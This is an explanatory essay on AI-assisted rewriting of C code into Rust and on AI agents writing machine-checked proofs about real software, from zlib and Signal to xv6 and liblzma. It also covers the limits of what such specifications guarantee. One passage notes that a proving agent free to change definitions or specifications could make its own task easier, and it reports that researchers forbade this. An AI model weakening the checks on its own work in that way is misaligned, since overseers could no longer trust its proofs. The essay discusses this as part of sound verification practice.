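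In a larger experiment, Intel's tool translated 112,000 lines of C from a Git client into safe Rust, at about 55 cents for each of roughly 4,600 pieces, or some $2,500 in total. The engineers deliberately left out the existing tests. The result compiled with no unsafe blocks, but the command `git blame` crashed immediately, partly because the program compared two memory addresses instead of their contents. With an AI assistant, the engineers spent eight hours and $6.50 getting the official benchmark to run and `git blame` to produce identical output on one repository. The compiler guaranteed memory safety throughout, but it could not detect that the program did the wrong thing.

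Some developers have rewritten software in Rust without waiting for DARPA. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* covers Bun, a program for running JavaScript, whose creator wanted to eliminate errors such as using memory after freeing it.

The most ambitious plan is *The Great Refactor* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It proposes a nonprofit that would translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030 for $100 million. The nonprofit would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers, and work with those maintainers so that people adopt the new versions. About 70% of the budget would pay for expert staff, because human review has become the bottleneck.

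That is $1 per line, compared with $362 for seL4 and its proof. IFP expects savings of about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at $4.8 million per incident, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Avoiding one vulnerability therefore saves $27,000 on average, so saving $2 billion would require avoiding about 74,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities, or one per 1,350 lines translated. I wouldn't rely much on the $2 billion estimate, but the project would break even if it avoided a twentieth as many vulnerabilities.

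### A buffer size that wraps to zero

A memory-safe translation can be faithful to the original code and still contain an old mistake. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the firm Runtime Verification found such a mistake while rewriting part of the Linux kernel. The code reads the descriptors in which a USB camera lists its video formats. It already had memory vulnerabilities in 2008 and 2024, and the later one was used in an attack that unlocked phones.

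The engineers copied the C code out of the kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust with AI assistance, and used fuzzing to compare the two. After they resolved the mismatches it found, the versions agreed on all 54,019 runs, which covered 93% of the possible jumps between blocks of code.

One mismatch concerned the size of a video buffer. The engineers had compiled the C without a setting that the kernel uses to define what happens when a number overflows its type. With the setting restored, the two versions computed the same size, but the engineers found that this size was wrong.

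The code multiplies bits per pixel by width by height, then divides by 8 to get bytes. Take 32 bits per pixel and a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels:

32 × 16,384 × 8,192 = 2^5 × 2^14 × 2^13 = 2^32

A 32-bit integer keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the product, which are all zero here, so the code records a size of 0 bytes for a frame that needs 2^32 / 8 bytes, or 512 MiB. If the frame is one pixel taller, the code records 64 KiB, which is also far too small but looks more plausible.

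Fuzzing for crashes could easily miss this, because storing a zero does not crash anything by itself. Comparing the two versions also doesn't help when both store the same zero. The engineers noticed the problem only because of their compiler setting. An arithmetic overflow detector could catch it if testers turn it on. The AIxCC final included a planted overflow that needed such a detector, and only one of the seven systems handled it.

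Rust's runtime checks would not necessarily catch the overflow in the multiplication. By default, Rust stops on overflow in debug builds but wraps around in optimized ones, and a faithful translation has to reproduce the wrap anyway. But if the program later tried to write a frame into the empty buffer, Rust would halt it, while C could overwrite adjacent memory. The engineers confirmed this kind of difference by putting the 2024 flaw back into both versions, which made the C code write outside its buffer and the Rust code stop.

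Whether a proof would expose the bug depends on the theorem. A proof of memory safety would succeed despite the wrong size, as long as no access went outside the allocated memory. A proof that the Rust behaves exactly like the C would succeed too. The proof would fail and expose the bug only if someone had thought to write a specification that gives the correct size in ordinary arithmetic, without wrapping. Runtime Verification's own theorems, in Lean, concern memory safety and unexpected halts, and the work on halts was unfinished in August 2026.

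The engineers found no live security hole in the kernel, because every routine that copies video data takes its limit from the memory actually allocated. But a size of zero makes the video setup fail, and it can crash kernels that treat warnings as fatal. Someone else had reported the same defect ten days earlier, which is slight further evidence that bug hunters' discoveries overlap.

### What share of vulnerabilities does memory safety remove?

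IFP attributes around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory errors, and Arvinte and Cornelius attribute up to 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities to them. This is the best argument for translation. If the figure holds for a given library, translating it to safe Rust removes more than two-thirds of its vulnerabilities without anyone having to specify what the library should do. Both PHP flaws were memory errors.

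The usual success story is Android, where IFP reports that memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of vulnerabilities in six years. That share would also fall if other flaws increased. If the number of other flaws stayed constant, memory errors fell by 90% and total vulnerabilities by 68%. Google achieved this mostly by writing new code in safer languages, so Android's improvement is only indirect evidence for translating old code.

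The remaining 30% includes errors of logic, which a faithful translation preserves. FuzzingBrain found an authentication bypass in curl's connection reuse, and Rust's compiler would have accepted the same mistake. The team also found many flaws in Java programs, which are already memory-safe, including some that let a file expand until it exhausts the computer's memory. As defenders remove memory errors, IFP expects attackers to turn to the flaws that remain.

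Rust code also still needs unsafe blocks wherever it interacts with C or hardware, and a mistake there can corrupt memory that the safe code relies on. When a bug would have let an attacker take over a C program, Rust often stops the program instead. That is nearly always better for a photo viewer, but an attacker who can stop the controller of a pump or a power line at will may not need to do anything more.

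## AI-written proofs of real software and what they guarantee

Translating software into Rust requires no specification, so it cannot catch a program that is memory-safe but does the wrong thing. A proof can, but people used to object that proofs took too much expert labor. The proof of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years. In 2026 AI agents wrote machine-checked proofs about a messaging protocol, an operating-system kernel and more than a hundred open-source libraries. Several of these projects took only weeks or months, so expert labor is less of an obstacle now, but the proofs vary widely in what they cover.

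### What happens when a proof gets stuck

Most of these projects use the same loop. People write or approve a specification, AI agents write a proof, and the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The agents then try again. If they keep failing, the program or the specification may be wrong.

*Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a C function that counts the elements of a list by adding 1 to a counter for each. Its specification requires it to return the list's length. The proof fails at the addition because a signed 32-bit counter cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Engineers can use a wider counter or restrict the specification to lists that fit the current one. Restricting the specification allows the proof to succeed without changing the function, but every caller must then show that its list is short enough.

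An agent that is free to change definitions or specifications can always make its own job easier. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) therefore forbade their proving agents to change either. An agent that found a goal unprovable had to stop, explain why and propose a fix for a person to approve. In one case the proof allowed for a combination of two internal states that the C code could never reach. The agent reported the gap, a person approved a stronger condition, and agents then proved that condition at the nine places that had to establish it.

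Nobody has to read the finished proofs, but Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, gives two reasons their contents can still matter. Engineers must repair proofs when the code changes, and a complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory. Checking a single file of the liblzma proof could take hours and 20 GB of memory.

### Rewriting zlib in Lean

The zlib conversion, de Moura's early example of the verified stack, began with a rewrite. Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, wrote a new version of the compression library in Lean. The new version passed the old library's test suite, and Claude then proved theorems about it. The main one, which *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* prints in full, amounts to this:

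For any data smaller than 1 GiB and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original data.

The size limit is only a by-product of how Claude built the proof. A more important restriction is that the theorem covers only data the library itself compressed, and an attacker can send archives made by other means. The theorem would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, so the evidence that the new library behaves like the old one came from the tests instead.

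In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer describes a fuzzing campaign against a program verified in Lean. The programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent running the campaign would not know the code was verified. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it.

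One was in the archive parser, about which nobody had proved anything. The parser reads a size from the file's header and tries to allocate that much memory, so a 156-byte file that claims to hold several exabytes crashes the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which compiled Lean programs depend. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit integer wraps around at 2^64, so for the largest possible n:

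(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23, which wraps to 23

The runtime sets aside 23 bytes and then lets the program read up to n bytes into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the camera driver's empty buffer, but it is in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean 4 released until then.

The verified code's clean record is also weaker evidence for the value of proof than it looks, because Lean is memory-safe and a rewrite in safe Rust would probably have avoided most of the same memory errors. The proof added the round-trip guarantee.

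### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A rewrite protects only the people who switch to it. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, instead published proofs about libraries already in use. The starting point was OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Libraries there come with entry points, short functions that accept a string of bytes and pass it to the library. A fuzzer calls an entry point with millions of generated strings and watches for crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into specifications that cover every string:

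For every input under 64 MiB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The method scales because nobody has to work out what each library is for. The entry points already existed, and "does not crash" means the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. For cJSON, a small library that reads a common data format, 391 lines of code needed about 630,000 lines of proof.

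The attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat, and Claude prepared fixes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. Anthropic sells the model that did the work, but this conflict of interest matters little for proofs that a checker has accepted.

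The guarantee covers only single-threaded programs with a fixed amount of memory, and only the code that the entry points reach. It leaves out dynamic linking, which most programs use to load their libraries, and hardware faults such as those behind Rowhammer. It applies to code compiled for RISC-V, while most servers have x86 or Arm processors. A fix to the C source helps on every processor, but the theorem does not apply to a different binary.

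The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented an end-to-end proof about an ordinary 64-bit x86 Linux program. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

Some of the work went beyond ruling out crashes. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format. This is functional correctness for existing code, and it was possible because the standard had existed for decades.

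### Signal's messages

In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved much more about a far smaller amount of software. Cryptographers had long studied the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, but a coding error can make software insecure even when its protocol is sound. The researchers linked Signal's library, libsignal, into a small command-line program for one-to-one conversations, compiled it for 64-bit Arm, and proved security properties of the resulting machine code.

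The work took four weeks. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) puts the proof at over three million lines of Lean, while *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives about 6.5 million, citing the research paper. Either way, people need to trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the security specifications and a mathematical description of the Arm instructions.

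The proofs cover four properties:

- **Confidentiality:** an attacker cannot read the messages.
- **Authenticity:** an attacker cannot forge them.
- **Forward secrecy:** someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

All four results rely on assumptions about basic cryptographic building blocks, such as the cipher, that nobody has proved unbreakable. The proofs typically show that anyone who could read the messages could also break one of these building blocks. The four results also cover only attackers with ordinary computers. Against a future quantum computer, the researchers proved only that the opening handshake stays secret, and they did so in a symbolic model, which assumes that nobody can decrypt anything without the right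 key.

The proof does not cover key generation or the rest of libsignal. Omitting key generation is serious because an attacker who can guess the keys can read the messages even though the theorems still hold. In October 2026, OpenNET reported that a key-generation error at the certificate authority eMudhra had made it possible to obtain certificates for any website.

### A kernel, a decompressor and the size of proofs

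In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel written for teaching. The work took 102 days, including building the framework, so the two spent at most about seven person-months on it.

Their main theorem is about what appears on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors. This has to hold while eight processor cores run at once and the disk writes directly to memory, even if the power fails at any moment. The proof therefore covers the boot code and multiple cores, which seL4's proofs leave out.

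The proof covers less than seL4's in other respects. It does not rule out one program's data leaking to another. It also does not guarantee that the system makes progress, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy the theorem. The researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does print.

The agents found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors. Finding the RISC-V bug is encouraging because the model is part of the trusted base, where a proof checker would not flag a mistake. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the layers of the proof and wrote prompts for the agents that totaled about three times the length of the paper.

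The liblzma team proved that 22 decompression functions are memory-safe and match a model of what each should do. The largest function took 70 days and 1,595 agent sessions. The proof exposed an operation on null pointers that the C standard leaves undefined, and the theorem about the main function excludes the call that triggers it. The team also had to restructure that function's central loop because their tool could not handle the original, so applying the result to the published library requires a further argument that the two versions are equivalent.

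Proof sizes differ enormously between projects:

| Project | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof lines per line of code | Subject of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 (7,500 verified) | 200,000 | 27 per verified line | C source |
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 240 | Compiled kernel, hardware and some user programs |
| liblzma's main function | 338 | 183,268 | 542 | C source after macro expansion |
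| cJSON | 391 | 630,000 | 1,600 | Compiled program |

The ratios of proof to code don't measure how hard the proofs were or how well the agents did. The xv6 ratio is inflated because the proof covers user programs that the code count leaves out. In liblzma, macros expand the main function's 338 lines to 1,934. Counting only the central proofs, this function needed 301 lines of proof per line of C, while a simpler one needed 47. Per statement after expansion, they needed almost the same amount, 37.5 and 38.3 lines. Repetition also adds length, since blocks copied word for word make up about 42% of the lines in the main function's separately extracted proofs. Agents have little reason to factor out such blocks, as a human author would have done.

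These projects show that agents can do most of the work of writing proofs. The total cost is less clear. Shlyakhtun and colleagues note that they have no human-only baseline and no full record of review time or computing costs. Verifying large programs is also still far off. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, Linux's 40 million lines would need nearly 10 billion lines of proof, about 50 times what Anthropic and Theorem produced, and this assumes that effort grows no faster than the code.

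### Can a specification keep intruders out?

The main objection to these results concerns the theorem statements, not the proofs. Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its definitions. It cannot establish whether those definitions describe the real program or whether the theorem states the property anyone wanted proved.

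"Does not crash" is a weak guarantee by this standard. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in liblzma itself to get in through ssh. The attack used the library's build and release process, not a memory error, so a proof that the source code was memory-safe would not have stopped it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes more generally that logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules of how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

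Tegmark and Omohundro's answer in 2023 was to state the right property, and they thought it easy to specify that nobody gets in without valid credentials. A first version really is easy:

If the server opens a session for an account, someone has presented valid credentials for that account.

This is worth proving because it would rule out a bug that let someone skip the password check. Neither Rust nor a proof that the program doesn't crash rules that out. But an attacker would still have at least three ordinary ways to get in.

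A thief who logs in with a stolen password presents valid credentials, so the login satisfies the specification. The intended rule is that only the account's owner gets in, but a server cannot detect who is typing. Requiring a second factor makes theft harder, but the server still cannot tell whether the person presenting the credentials is the owner.

Password resets are worse, because a person who has forgotten a password has no valid credentials. The specification must either forbid resets or count something else as a credential, such as a code sent by email. If it accepts emailed codes, anyone who controls the email account has valid credentials. If help desk staff can also reset passwords, the theorem's guarantee depends on how well they check who is asking.

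Timing leaks are different, because a better specification can deal with them. Suppose a server compares a secret 16-byte token with the user's guess one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It accepts only the correct token, so it meets the specification. But a guess with the right first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the token byte by byte, trying up to 256 values for each. That takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 different guesses, instead of up to 256^16, or 2^128. If engineers think of the leak in advance, they can exclude it by also proving that no branch or memory address depends on the secret, as HACL\*'s developers did.

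The 2023 claim holds for a specification of the login code, but not for the goal of keeping intruders out, which depends partly on people and on other companies' systems.

### Checking the specification

If AI writes the specifications too, they may not say what was intended. Tolmach and Klaus describe a model that had to formalize the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45.) The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is never true, and the formal version can be proved even though the original claim is false. In another test they cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

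Specifications can also be too weak, like the one for ordering two numbers, which a pair of zeros satisfied. Li and colleagues show a less obvious case, in which a function adds an element to a list but its first specification requires only that some list exist afterward.

One remedy, proposed by de Moura, is to use a simple, obviously correct program as the specification. People can test such a specification by running it. Anthropic and Theorem had Claude write an interpreter for part of Python and prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behavior. The interpreter agreed with CPython, the standard interpreter, on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

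Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents copy 4,071 of CPython's functions into Lean and test each copy against the original before proving anything about it. This led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The method clearly finds bugs, but the theorems are about the copies, and only tests connect the copies to the C code.

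Human review is another remedy. In Li and colleagues' study, reviewing the specifications took between 10 minutes and 8 hours for each of seven cases, which together contained 259 functions. One reviewer questioned a restriction on the order of calls in a cryptographic module, and this exposed an out-of-bounds read that the module's developers have since fixed. Reviewing Signal's 26,000 trusted lines is a much bigger job. They are a tiny fraction of the proof, but they are nearly twice the length of seL4's C code and abstract specification combined. Later projects should at least be able to reuse the description of the Arm processor, which would leave them less to review.

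Old bugs provide a third check. The Signal team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program and obtained machine-checked proofs that each one violated a security theorem. If the theorem had still held with a known bug in the code, the specification would have been too weak. Two bugs are a small sample, and the method can only test for mistakes people have already made. But most widely used software has a long public list of past bugs, and with agents writing the proofs, a team could test hundreds of them.
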